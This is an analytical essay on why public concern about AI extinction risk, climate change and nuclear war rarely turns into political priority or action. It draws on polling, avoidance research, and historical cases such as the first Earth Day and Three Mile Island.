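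Residents knew about global warming and cared about it. *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from Norgaard's book, quotes a woman called Vigdis, who was often afraid of global warming when she sat down and thought about it but said it didn't enter her everyday life. Kjersti, a teacher, said, "We live in one way, and we think in another," and called this a skill. The sociologist Stanley Cohen called such cases implicatory denial, in which people accept the facts but not what would normally follow from them.

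Norgaard traces the skill to shared rules about conversation, emotion and attention:

- Climate change was hard to talk about. People were unsure of the facts and had no solution to offer, and the subject didn't suit ordinary conversation.
- Adults were supposed to be tough and in control, so showing fear or helplessness broke a rule. Parents found the subject especially difficult to discuss with their children.
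- People kept their attention on local matters and the near future. They limited how much they read about the climate, avoided thinking too far ahead and concentrated on things they could do something about.

Residents also had stock remarks for when the subject did come up, such as that Norway is a small country, or that at least Norwegians weren't as bad as the Americans. Norgaard calls the result socially organized denial. She draws on the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that we learn from the people around us what to ignore, much as we learn to look away tactfully when a stranger does something embarrassing. Once we have learned to ignore something, it seems irrelevant.

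Vigdis meets the first test of avoidance, because thinking about the climate upset her. It is unclear how many of her neighbors felt the same. One man covered his eyes as he said that people "want to protect themselves a bit", but he was talking about people in general. Norgaard also cites the sociologist Ketil Skogen, who found that young people in another rural Norwegian community thought global environmental threats were abstract and irrelevant, which sounds like low salience. Zerubavel could reply that they had learned to find the threats irrelevant, but then almost any lack of interest would count as denial. Observing one town, without a similar town for comparison, can show how people keep a subject out of daily life, but not how much more they would do about it if they stopped.

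Bygdaby may also be a poor guide to AI because people there had reason to feel guilty. Norwegians prided themselves on protecting nature while their country grew rich on oil. A father called Eirik told Norgaard that he felt guilty about flying abroad on holiday but didn't want his family to miss what their friends enjoyed. Most people who fear extinction from AI do not think they are causing it, so they have one less reason to avoid thinking about it.

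In the 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, people slightly overestimated how many others thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely. If many people feared AI but kept quiet about it, we would expect them to underestimate how many others shared their fear.

### Fear of nuclear war

The same puzzle arose with nuclear war. In 1986 the survey researchers Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick asked why so few Americans named it as the country's most important problem when so many feared it. By then many psychiatrists thought people were suppressing their fear.

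The best-known version came from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. He had studied Hiroshima survivors who were in shock and unable to respond to their surroundings, a condition he called "psychic numbing". He later argued that everyone in the nuclear age suffers from it to some degree. We know that we could all die at any moment but carry on as if we didn't know, which Lifton called the "absurdity of the double life". Norgaard adapted that phrase when she wrote that the people of Bygdaby lived in a "double reality".

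Numbing is not quite the same as avoidance. Someone who is numb feels little even when facing the danger, while someone who avoids it would feel a great deal and for that reason doesn't face it. (Psychologists now also use "psychic numbing" for the way large death tolls fail to move us in proportion to their size. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, lists it among the reasons why people support nuclear strikes. Numbing of that kind doesn't require any hidden fear.)

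*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, provides the fullest evidence from the period. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske calculates that these answers implied about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most people seldom thought about nuclear war, worried relatively little and did nothing about it.

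When researchers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, the typical person reported fear, terror and worry. That counts against the strong claim that people had become too numb to feel the threat, since such people should not have reported fear when asked. Most also supported a freeze on both sides' nuclear weapons. They were willing to discuss the subject when someone else brought it up, as we would expect of people who had other things on their minds.

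In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a heavily publicized television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. The broadcast provided something close to an experiment, and dozens of research teams surveyed people before or after it.

If avoidance were the main problem, such a vivid film about nuclear war should have driven many people to shut the subject out. Instead, people reported thinking about it more, whether or not they had watched the film, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film itself. Some called an antinuclear group's free telephone number or contacted other organizations, mostly to ask for information. After several weeks, people were thinking about the subject less. Their views on arms control and their confidence that they could influence policy hardly changed throughout.

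I read this as better evidence for low salience than for avoidance, but it doesn't rule avoidance out. In one survey, people were far less likely after the film to say they put the threat of nuclear war out of their minds, so some must have been doing that before. Some viewers said the film left them numb. Callers to a telephone line are also a small, self-selected group, so they tell us little about the people who changed the channel.

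Fiske also describes a study that grouped people by their outlook on nuclear war. Those who thought war quite possible but impossible to prevent reported little anxiety. Antinuclear activists, by contrast, believed that citizens could prevent a war, thought about it for several minutes a day, and in some studies worried more than other people. Avoidance could explain this difference, because people who feel powerless have the most to gain from not thinking about the danger. But they may instead have accepted the danger, as many people accept that they will die one day.

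Much of this research was hasty. Many of Fiske's sources were unpublished conference papers, and some relied on college students. Later work has done little to settle the question. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Kause, Fischer and colleagues searched for studies published since the end of the Cold War. They found 256 suitable ones and concluded that the field still consists largely of scattered, one-off projects.

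Climate research offers a cleaner comparison. Yeager and colleagues got many more mentions of global warming just by asking about the world's future instead of the country today. People trying to keep a frightening thought out of mind would be unlikely to bring it up after such a small change of wording, so those asked about the country today probably left out global warming because the question was about the present.

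### What is known about AI

There is little direct evidence that people avoid thinking about extinction from AI. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether people turn down free information about it, or whether those most distressed by the idea are the quickest to stop thinking about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people push away reminders of death, but their main survey finding is that people rank AI below other problems, which would be just as likely if people rarely thought about AI.

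The AI Impacts survey offers some indirect evidence. Its invitation didn't mention risk, so nobody could have declined it in order to avoid questions about extinction. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, so few researchers found the subject unpleasant enough to quit. But they were paid to continue, and typing a number into a box takes much less thought than reading about how an AI catastrophe might happen.

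The public also readily answers questions about the risk. Britons were about twice as likely to pick AI from a list of causes of extinction as to name it unprompted, as we would expect if they rarely think of the idea but aren't repelled by it. However, more Americans told YouGov in 2026 than in 2023 that they were "not sure" how concerned they were about AI ending humanity. That answer could come from people who would rather not think about the question or from people who don't know.

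Most Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. They may be successfully avoiding the thought, or they may just not be worried, and we can't tell which from the survey. The Harvard event can't settle the question either, because everyone in the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction.

The medical findings give some reason to expect avoidance. Most people see nothing they could do about extinction from AI, which makes it more like Huntington's disease than diabetes. But an article about AI is less threatening than a blood test, which gives a definite answer about one's own body. Because the article gives no such answer, it can also leave a reader more anxious without settling anything, which is one of the situations in which Golman and colleagues expect people to prefer ignorance. We can't tell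 which effect is larger without testing it.

### Explaining away the unworried

If someone treats every disagreement about AI risk as denial, no evidence could count against the claim that people are avoiding the thought. People who are worried themselves may be tempted to conclude that a neighbor who isn't frightened of AI is in denial, and to take the neighbor's calm explanation of why the risk is small as a sign of deeper denial.

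Fiske made this objection in 1986, although she was worried about nuclear war herself. People tend to overestimate how many others share their attitudes, so a researcher who feels urgency will easily assume that everyone else feels it too and has suppressed it. She describes a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying. The friend believed she couldn't change her odds, seldom worried and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and adaptable, while others looked at the same behavior and said she was denying reality.

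The objection doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at one in a million and can say why, because that person has no frightening belief to avoid. Avoidance is a reasonable suggestion for Maria, who stated a 10% risk, but we would need to see some sign of distress or effort before preferring it to the simpler idea that she was thinking about something else. Fear of nuclear war correlated with lower saving in 1990, which is a small sign that people don't always shut such fears out of their plans.

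Worried people can avoid information too. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues in which participants read an estimate of how much US temperatures would rise by 2100, and then a second that was either better or worse. People who believed strongly in climate change adjusted their own estimates more when the news was bad. People with weak belief lowered theirs when the news was good and ignored it when it was bad. Someone who has built a career or a circle of friends around the danger of AI has a similar reason to skip reassuring research.

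Researchers could adapt the herpes experiment to test both groups fairly. They would first ask people for their probability of extinction from AI, how much the thought distresses them, and whether they think they could do anything about it. Some time later, they would offer each person $10 to read a randomly assigned three-minute article. One article would explain why AI might kill everyone, another would explain why it probably won't, and a third would be about something dull, to measure how many people just don't want to read.

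If avoidance is common, people like Maria should refuse the alarming article more often than the dull one, and more often than people who put the risk near zero. The most distressed people should refuse it most often. If the refusal rates were 15% and 5%, roughly those for the two herpes tests, about 140 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could also tell half the participants beforehand about something effective they could do. Worried people in that half should then refuse less often, as people did when a disease had a treatment.

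People might accept the article for the money and then skim it, so the researchers would also need to measure attention. In 1967, Timothy Brock and Joe Balloun did this by playing smokers and nonsmokers recorded speeches covered in static, which listeners could clear for a moment by pressing a button. Smokers pressed more often during a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than during one that supported it, and nonsmokers did the reverse. If people who fear extinction from AI leave the static on during a frightening speech about it, and people who don't fear it press the button throughout, it would be reasonable to say the first group is avoiding the thought. If both groups press equally often, campaigners should stop telling unworried people that they are in denial.

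## Does concern about climate change show the same gap?

Americans worry about climate change far more than they prioritize it, even though scientists have warned about it for decades and 46% of Americans say they have personally felt its effects. In April, 66% of the 1,068 adults surveyed for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, were very or somewhat worried about global warming. Gallup's March poll, which used different answer options, also found 66% worried, with 44% worried "a great deal" and 22% "a fair amount". Nearly half of Americans expect to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes, according to YouGov's *Nearly half of Americans think they will see catastrophic impacts* (2026).

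Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) show that few voters rank the issue highly. Respondents in both polls chose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. The AI worry figures in the table below come from YouGov's April question about the end of the human race. The last row comes from Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which offered no list.

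| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried | 66% | 45% |
| Very worried | 29% | 18% |
| First or second biggest issue, May 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| First or second biggest issue, July 2026 | 6% | 4% |
| Most important issue, open question, June 2026 | 1% | no category |

About one and a half times as many Americans worry about climate change as about AI ending humanity, but hardly more voters rank it among their top two issues. A low ranking is therefore not unique to AI or to dangers that sound like science fiction.

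Non-attitudes are also a weaker explanation for the gap on climate change. After decades of news coverage, 49% of Americans are "extremely" or "very" sure that global warming is happening. People can evidently hold a firm belief about a serious danger and still not mention it when a pollster asks for the top issues. Beliefs about AI may be much less firm, but AI's low ranking alone doesn't prove that they are.

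*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, found that more voters support climate action than prioritize it. In November 2025, 59% of 990 registered voters preferred a candidate who supports action on global warming, but 35% said the issue would be "very important" to their vote in 2026, ranking it 24th out of 25 issues. The researchers then showed each voter the issues they had rated highest and asked for the single most important one. Only 1% chose global warming, compared with an average of 4% per issue.

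Republicans' lack of interest explains little of this. Among Democrats, 61% called global warming very important to their vote, but only 2% called it the most important issue, while 30% chose protecting democracy. Most of the people who don't rank climate change first are on the side that wants action, but they consider other issues more pressing.

### What people do and pay

In the November survey, 19% of voters said they had signed a petition about global warming in the past year, 13% had donated money to an organization working on it and 10% had contacted an official. Only 2% were taking part in a campaign to persuade politicians, although another 11% said they would "definitely" join one. In April 2026, 29% of adults said they had rewarded a company for its climate efforts by buying its products at least once in 12 months, and 69% said they rarely or never discussed global warming with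 family and friends. Norgaard observed a similar silence in Norway.

These figures are self-reported, so they are probably too high. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes a more direct test by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, who ran five surveys with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% of participants said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF. When the researchers gave them the chance, 4% did.

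Tiede warns against comparing the two figures too directly, since people might give more if they had time to think and could choose the charity. Even so, nine people said yes for every one who paid. If people overstate their willingness to act on AI by as much, a fundraiser should expect donations from a few percent of people when 37% promise money for AI safety in a poll.

People's stated willingness to contribute can still help identify who will give more, even when it greatly exaggerates how many will give. In a separate sample of about 2,000 Americans, people who said they would contribute 1% of their income gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't.

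### Why worried people don't do more

The best-known account of the barriers to acting on concern is *Mind the Gap* (2002), by the environmental researchers Anja Kollmuss and Julian Agyeman. It reviews about thirty years of work, beginning with models from the early 1970s in which knowledge leads to concern and concern leads to action. Campaigners designed many programs on that assumption, but people often learned more without changing their behavior.

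Kollmuss and Agyeman divide the other influences into external and internal ones. External influences include infrastructure, prices and social norms. Someone who lives far from a bus stop will probably drive, however much they know about emissions. Internal influences include motivation, values, emotional involvement, sense of control, and priorities, which usually begin with oneself and one's family. Old habits also get in the way, so a person who has decided to cycle to work may still drive.

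The review emphasizes a distinction that the sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer drew between acts that involve little expense, time or inconvenience and acts that involve more. Environmental attitudes predict recycling fairly well, but driving and flying much less well.

Feelings don't reliably turn concern into action, partly because carbon dioxide is invisible and most environmental damage builds up slowly. People who do feel distressed may respond with denial or apathy, or decide that governments and companies should deal with the problem.

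The account's weakness is that it lists so many barriers, with no measure of how much each matters, that it can explain almost any inaction after the fact. It also mainly covers private behavior. A poor bus service can explain why a worried person drives, but not why the same person leaves climate change out of a list of top issues. Of the barriers in the review, only priorities help much to explain both.

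### Do people underestimate how many others would act?

People may also hold back because they expect others to. Interviewers for the 2021 and 2022 Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* (2024) reports that 69% said yes. The interviewers also asked people to estimate how many out of 100 others in their country would be willing. The average guess was 43 overall, and it was too low in every country.

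For each extra percentage point in a person's guess of how many others were willing to contribute, that person was 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing too. If higher guesses make people more willing, correcting the 26-point underestimate would raise the share of the world's population willing to contribute by about 12 percentage points (26 × 0.46). But willing people may assume that others are like them. If so, telling everyone the true figure would achieve little.

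Experiments that correct people's underestimates of how many others support climate action have had mixed results. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found that the correction made Americans more willing to act. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) covers 11 countries, where people underestimated how common pro-climate views were by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the real figures did little except make them slightly more willing to express such views. In Tiede's experiments, people who heard that 68% of others were willing to donate became more likely to say they would donate too, but they did not clearly give more.

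Tiede and colleagues suspect that people are bad at estimating shares of large groups. Their participants guessed too low for common attitudes and too high for rare acts, so their errors were toward the middle. They thought 23% of others had donated to WWF, nearly six times the true figure. This bias can't fully explain the worldwide result, because a guess pulled from 69% toward 50% shouldn't end up at 43%. Perhaps some people were guessing how many would actually pay, in which case 43% was not pessimistic.

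Politicians make the same error. *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, by Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, compared the views of 1,599 serving German politicians with public surveys and found that the politicians underestimated people's willingness to support climate action. Their mistakes could matter more than ordinary citizens' because a politician who expects resistance may never propose a law. But a politician who has watched voters turn against a fuel tax has reason to doubt what people tell pollsters.

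Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of concern about AI. The closest is the 2023 Rethink Priorities question, on which people slightly overestimated the small share of Americans who thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. From Tiede's findings, we would expect people to overestimate such a small share and to underestimate the large majorities who want safety rules for AI. A pollster could easily check the second prediction.

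Related research gives some support to that second prediction. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2025) found that Americans underestimate how much others care about future generations. Fiore, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future*, propose that underestimating support for institutions that protect future generations weakens collective action. If people misjudge support for AI rules, the climate experiments suggest that correcting them would make them more willing to speak up but would have less effect on what they give or do.

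### Messages change opinions more than effort

The largest test of climate messages supports the same conclusion. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media, and effort on a dull task. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

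| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, on a 100-point scale | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Policy support, on a 100-point scale | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Reading material that provoked negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted | None | no increase |

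Several interventions reduced tree planting, including the three in the table. This may be partly because the longer interventions used up people's patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each one took, five of the 11 increased tree planting. A later paper, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, reports more encouraging results for making climate change feel closer and for questioning people's tendency to defend the existing system. So the first result doesn't prove that messages can't produce effort. The effects on belief were also small partly because participants' belief already averaged nearly 86 out of 100.

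Frightening messages had the most uneven results. They increased sharing even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change, but reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief. Warnings about extinction from AI could likewise spread widely while putting off the doubters whose support a law would need.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested AI messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. This fits the finding that it helps to make climate change feel closer. But given the tree-planting results, people may find a message convincing and still not do anything that takes effort.

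### Does a new worry drive out an old one?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat should make them worry less about existing ones. The Covid-19 pandemic was a natural test because it frightened almost everyone at once and was not directly related to the climate.

In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) studied six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about Covid-19, they paid less attention to climate change but were no less worried about it. The published version, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, therefore distinguishes a limited pool of worry from a limited pool of attention. It measured attention with surveys, news coverage and Twitter posts.

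On days with more Covid-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change. But researchers who surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 found little sign that concern had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the pandemic. In the United States, Gallup found that the share of people who worried a great deal about it was 46% in 2020 and never fell below 39% in the years that followed.

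This is direct evidence for the crowding-out that Wlezien described, but concern about the old issue doesn't necessarily recover when a crisis ends. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* (2026), the share of Americans who put Covid-19 among the three most serious issues fell from 52% in 2022 to 20% in 2023. Climate change rose only from 26.5% to 28.1%, while inflation rose from 33% to 52%.

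By 2026 the share choosing climate change had fallen to 14.5%, although Gallup found worry about it close to its record high. The size of that drop is doubtful because the list of answers probably changed. The share choosing political conflict went from 27% in 2024 to exactly zero.

### Leaders, recessions and the weather

In 2017, the political scientists Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin reviewed research on American climate opinion. They found that most Americans accepted that the planet was warming but gave the issue low priority, and that views had come to depend heavily on party.

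Party leaders seem to have caused much of that division. In the autumn of 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for action on global warming before the Kyoto climate conference. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Average opinion hardly changed, but Democrats moved toward the administration's position and Republicans moved away from it.

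The parties have since moved much further apart. From 2009 to 2016 an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 the Republican figure fell to 6%.

Recessions may also reduce concern. Gallup's measure fell to 25% in 2011, when unemployment was still high after the financial crisis. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". But Republican politicians were turning against climate laws in the same years. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz followed the same individuals through the recession and found that belief in climate change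 had not fallen more in the places hit harder. Changing signals from politicians fitted the data better than local economic conditions did.

Warm weather has only a small effect on belief in global warming. Egan and Mullin found that for every 3°F the past week had been warmer than normal, Americans became about one percentage point more likely to believe there was solid evidence of global warming, though the effect soon faded. At that rate, a week 15°F warmer than normal would add about five points.

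### Has concern ever become votes?

Concern about climate change did show in votes in the European Parliament elections of May 2019, after months of school strikes. Germany's Greens won 20.5% of the vote, up from 10.7% five years earlier, and nearly half of German voters told exit pollsters that climate and the environment had mattered most to their choice. The Green group in the parliament grew to 74 of 751 seats.

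Five years later, the German Greens were back at 11.9%, and their group in the European Parliament had 53 of 720 seats. Yet the share of Europeans who called climate change a very serious problem in European Commission surveys had barely changed, from 79% in 2019 to 77% in 2023. By 2024, voters also faced a war in Ukraine, high energy bills and an argument about replacing gas boilers.

The votes still had lasting effects. In 2021, between the two elections, the European Union passed a law that commits it to net-zero emissions by 2050. Voters' concern can have a lasting effect even if it fades, as long as legislators act while it is high. European voters also had green parties to vote for and electoral systems that give small parties seats, while Americans who fear AI have no equivalent.

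Climate change could affect a close election in the United States if one party's position on it is unpopular, even though only 4% of voters rank the issue highly. Matthew Burgess and colleagues at the University of Colorado estimated in 2024 that views on climate change had moved the 2020 presidential vote about three points toward Joe Biden, which would have been enough to decide the election. This effect is hard to measure because voters' climate opinions are so closely tied to their other opinions.

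### How far the comparison with AI goes

Individuals have very little influence over climate change or AI catastrophe. An average American causes roughly 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, out of about 40 billion worldwide, so one who stopped emitting would cut the total by less than one part in two billion. Selfish people have almost no reason to stop, just as they have little reason to change jobs over AI.

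One difference is that every tonne of emissions someone avoids slightly reduces warming, whatever other people do. If one AI company stops and its competitors carry on, the danger may hardly change. But AI policy could need much less private sacrifice than climate policy has. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and governments could regulate them without asking the billions of people who burn fossil fuels to change how they travel and heat their homes.

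Experts have warned about both climate change and AI, but climate scientists agree far more. Up to 98% of them are convinced that humans are warming the planet, according to research cited by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction vary enormously, so anyone who dismisses the risk can find experts who agree. Closer agreement would remove that excuse, but there is little reason to think it would make AI a leading issue, since scientific consensus has not done that for global warming.

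Damage that people can see and measure hasn't made climate change a high priority either. In an April 2026 survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 47% of Americans thought global warming was already harming people in the United States. In the political part of the survey, 67% of voters thought it was affecting the cost of living. Only 2% of Americans told YouGov that they had lost work or pay because of AI. If people ignored extinction from AI only because it has no visible victims yet, we would expect climate change to rank much higher than it does.

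People worried about climate change also have obvious things they can do, such as insulating a house or taking the train, and some of these save money. That makes it harder to blame inaction entirely on a lack of options. But a household can't change national policy on its own, and only 37% of voters were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what the federal government does about global warming. AI campaigners have few useful private actions to offer, so they depend even more on persuading people that political action works.

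AI may not become as partisan an issue as climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in a March 2026 Pew Research Center poll wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, and that the gap has been at least 51 points for a decade. On AI policy, Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party. Liberals have recently become more worried than conservatives about extinction from AI, but party leaders have not yet given most voters a party position to adopt.

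If they did, the result might resemble what happened with climate change. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports that between 2014 and 2025 the share of liberal Democrats who called global warming very important to their vote rose by 12 points, while the share of conservative Republicans who did so fell by 4. Among all voters, the share rose by only 3 points. One committed party can pass laws when it is in power, but the other can repeal them, and an international agreement on AI would have to last under both.

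The greatest difference between climate change and AI may be speed. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, and 31 years passed before the German Greens doubled their vote. The slow political response did great harm, but countries could still cut their remaining emissions. People who put the risk from AI at 10% or more within a decade think catastrophe could come before public opinion has had a third as long to develop.

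## Which past events turned quiet public concern into political action?

In May 1969, 1% of Americans told White House pollsters that protecting the environment was important. Two years later 25% did, as President Richard Nixon's aide John Whitaker recalls in *Earth Day Recollections* (1988). The pollsters probably asked people to name important issues, since hardly anyone who is asked directly denies that clean air matters. The change must have been mostly in how readily people thought of the environment, because pollution had not grown nearly as much in those two years.

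### From a shock to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term in a 1984 book, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in the 1990s. On Birkland's definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so officials can't settle on an explanation before their critics hear the news. A slow rise in temperature doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a new survey of experts.

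An event does not change laws by itself. Kingdon described three "streams" that usually flow separately: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the chance to join these streams is often brief. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that someone may need to prepare a solution in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design one.

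A shock that leads to a law therefore has to get through several steps:

1. Something goes wrong in a way that people can see or easily imagine.
2. Journalists cover it heavily for long enough that politicians have to respond.
3. Organized groups offer a proposal they had already prepared.
4. Someone in government has both the power and a reason to adopt it.

If each step had an even chance, only one shock in 16 would get through all four.

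Public attention also fades, in stages that the economist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 essay, quoted at length in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). At first, a bad situation alarms only experts and a few interest groups. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Enthusiasm drops as people learn what they would have to give up for a solution. Some get discouraged, some get bored, and others avoid thinking about the problem because it threatens them. By then, a newer issue is usually competing for attention. After that, the problem gets only occasional notice, though still more than before the cycle began.

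Hogwood (1985) found that governments create and reorganize agencies most when public concern about an issue is at its peak or just afterwards. According to Downs, agencies and programs created at the peak nearly always outlast it. So even brief concern can have lasting effects, but campaigners have little time to use it.

### Santa Barbara and the first Earth Day

On 28 January 1969, a well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California. About 80,000 to 100,000 barrels of crude escaped within ten days, the largest spill in American waters up to then, and more than 3,500 birds died. Television viewers saw volunteers spreading straw on blackened beaches. Union Oil's president, Fred Hartley, told senators he was amazed at "the publicity for the loss of a few birds". His remark made the company easy to blame.

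Public priorities changed too late for the spill to explain the shift. The White House poll with the 1% result took place more than three months after oil reached the beaches. In Gallup's polls, pollution still ranked tenth among public concerns that summer, and it had risen to fifth by the summer of 1970.

However, public concern about pollution had already grown. Between 1965 and 1969, the share of people who called air pollution a serious problem rose from 28% to 69%, and the share for water pollution rose from 35% to 74%, according to *Earth Day Thirty Years Later*, published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. Much as with climate change now, most Americans in 1969 rated pollution as serious but hardly any ranked it first.

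Campaigners spent months organizing the first Earth Day. Lewis (1990) recounts in *The Spirit of the First Earth Day* that Senator Gaylord Nelson got the idea for environmental teach-ins in August 1969 from a magazine article about teach-ins against the Vietnam War. Nelson announced the plan in September and hired a 25-year-old, Denis Hayes, to run it on a budget of about $190,000. Groups against air pollution already existed in cities such as Los Angeles and Pittsburgh, and many volunteers had experience from the civil rights and antiwar movements. An estimated 20 million people took part on 22 April 1970, and Congress closed because so many politicians wanted to give speeches.

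A few days later Gallup asked people to choose three of ten problems for the government to work on. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reports that 53% chose reducing pollution, up from 17% in 1965. When everyone picks three of ten, the average problem gets 30%, so pollution had gone from well below average to well above it.

On 1 January 1970, before Earth Day, Nixon had signed a law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. That December, the Environmental Protection Agency opened and Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act. In 1972 Congress passed the Clean Water Act over Nixon's veto. In the 1970 elections, Hayes and other campaigners targeted twelve members of Congress with bad environmental records, the "Dirty Dozen", and seven lost, according to *Legacy of the First Earth Day*. Some of the seven might have lost anyway,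 but politicians who kept their seats couldn't be sure of that, which gave them an electoral reason to act.

It is hard to say how much of this the spill caused. Whitaker credits prosperity, television and new scientific findings, and doesn't mention Santa Barbara. The historian Adam Rome argues in *The Prehistory of Earth Day* that Earth Day helped create the movement by persuading people that pollution, pesticides and suburban sprawl were part of a single crisis. The spill probably helped start the organizing, which did more to change people's priorities. Santa Barbara's narrower demand, an end to drilling, failed. The government halted drilling in February 1969 but allowed it again in April.

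Attention then faded much as Downs described. In May 1971 three-quarters of Americans would accept small price increases to control pollution, but six in ten opposed large ones, Whitaker reports. Soon almost no one named pollution when asked an open question about the biggest problems. Yet the share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, according to Resources for the Future. People were again rating the problem as serious without ranking it among the biggest, but by then the laws were in force.

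### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. It released little radiation, with no detectable health effects, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

The Three Mile Island accident hurt few people but got enormous coverage. It took up 40% of television's evening news in the first week, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a power company that covers up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. Officials also contradicted one another. In J. Samuel Walker's history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), the chapter on Thursday is titled "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and the chapter on Friday is titled "Going to Hell in a Handbasket."

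Pollsters had been asking Americans for years whether they favored building more nuclear plants, so we can track how opinion changed after the Three Mile Island accident. The figures come from Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which reviews more than 40 polls.

| When | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
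| Shortly afterwards | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The autumn dip followed a presidential commission's report, which put the accident back in the news. About half of the lost lead returned within nine months. Even at the height of the alarm, the share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose only from 28% to 30%. So the accident temporarily made people less willing to build plants without persuading many of them that plants were more dangerous than they had thought.

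After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear regulator tightened its oversight of training, emergency planning and plant operation, changes it calls sweeping. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* judges that the official reforms were largely ineffective and that the industry did more by regulating itself. The industry set up its own safety institute within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The regulator and the industry are both describing their own work, so their accounts call for some caution. American utilities built fewer reactors in the 1980s, but rising costs and earlier regulation had already slowed construction before the accident.

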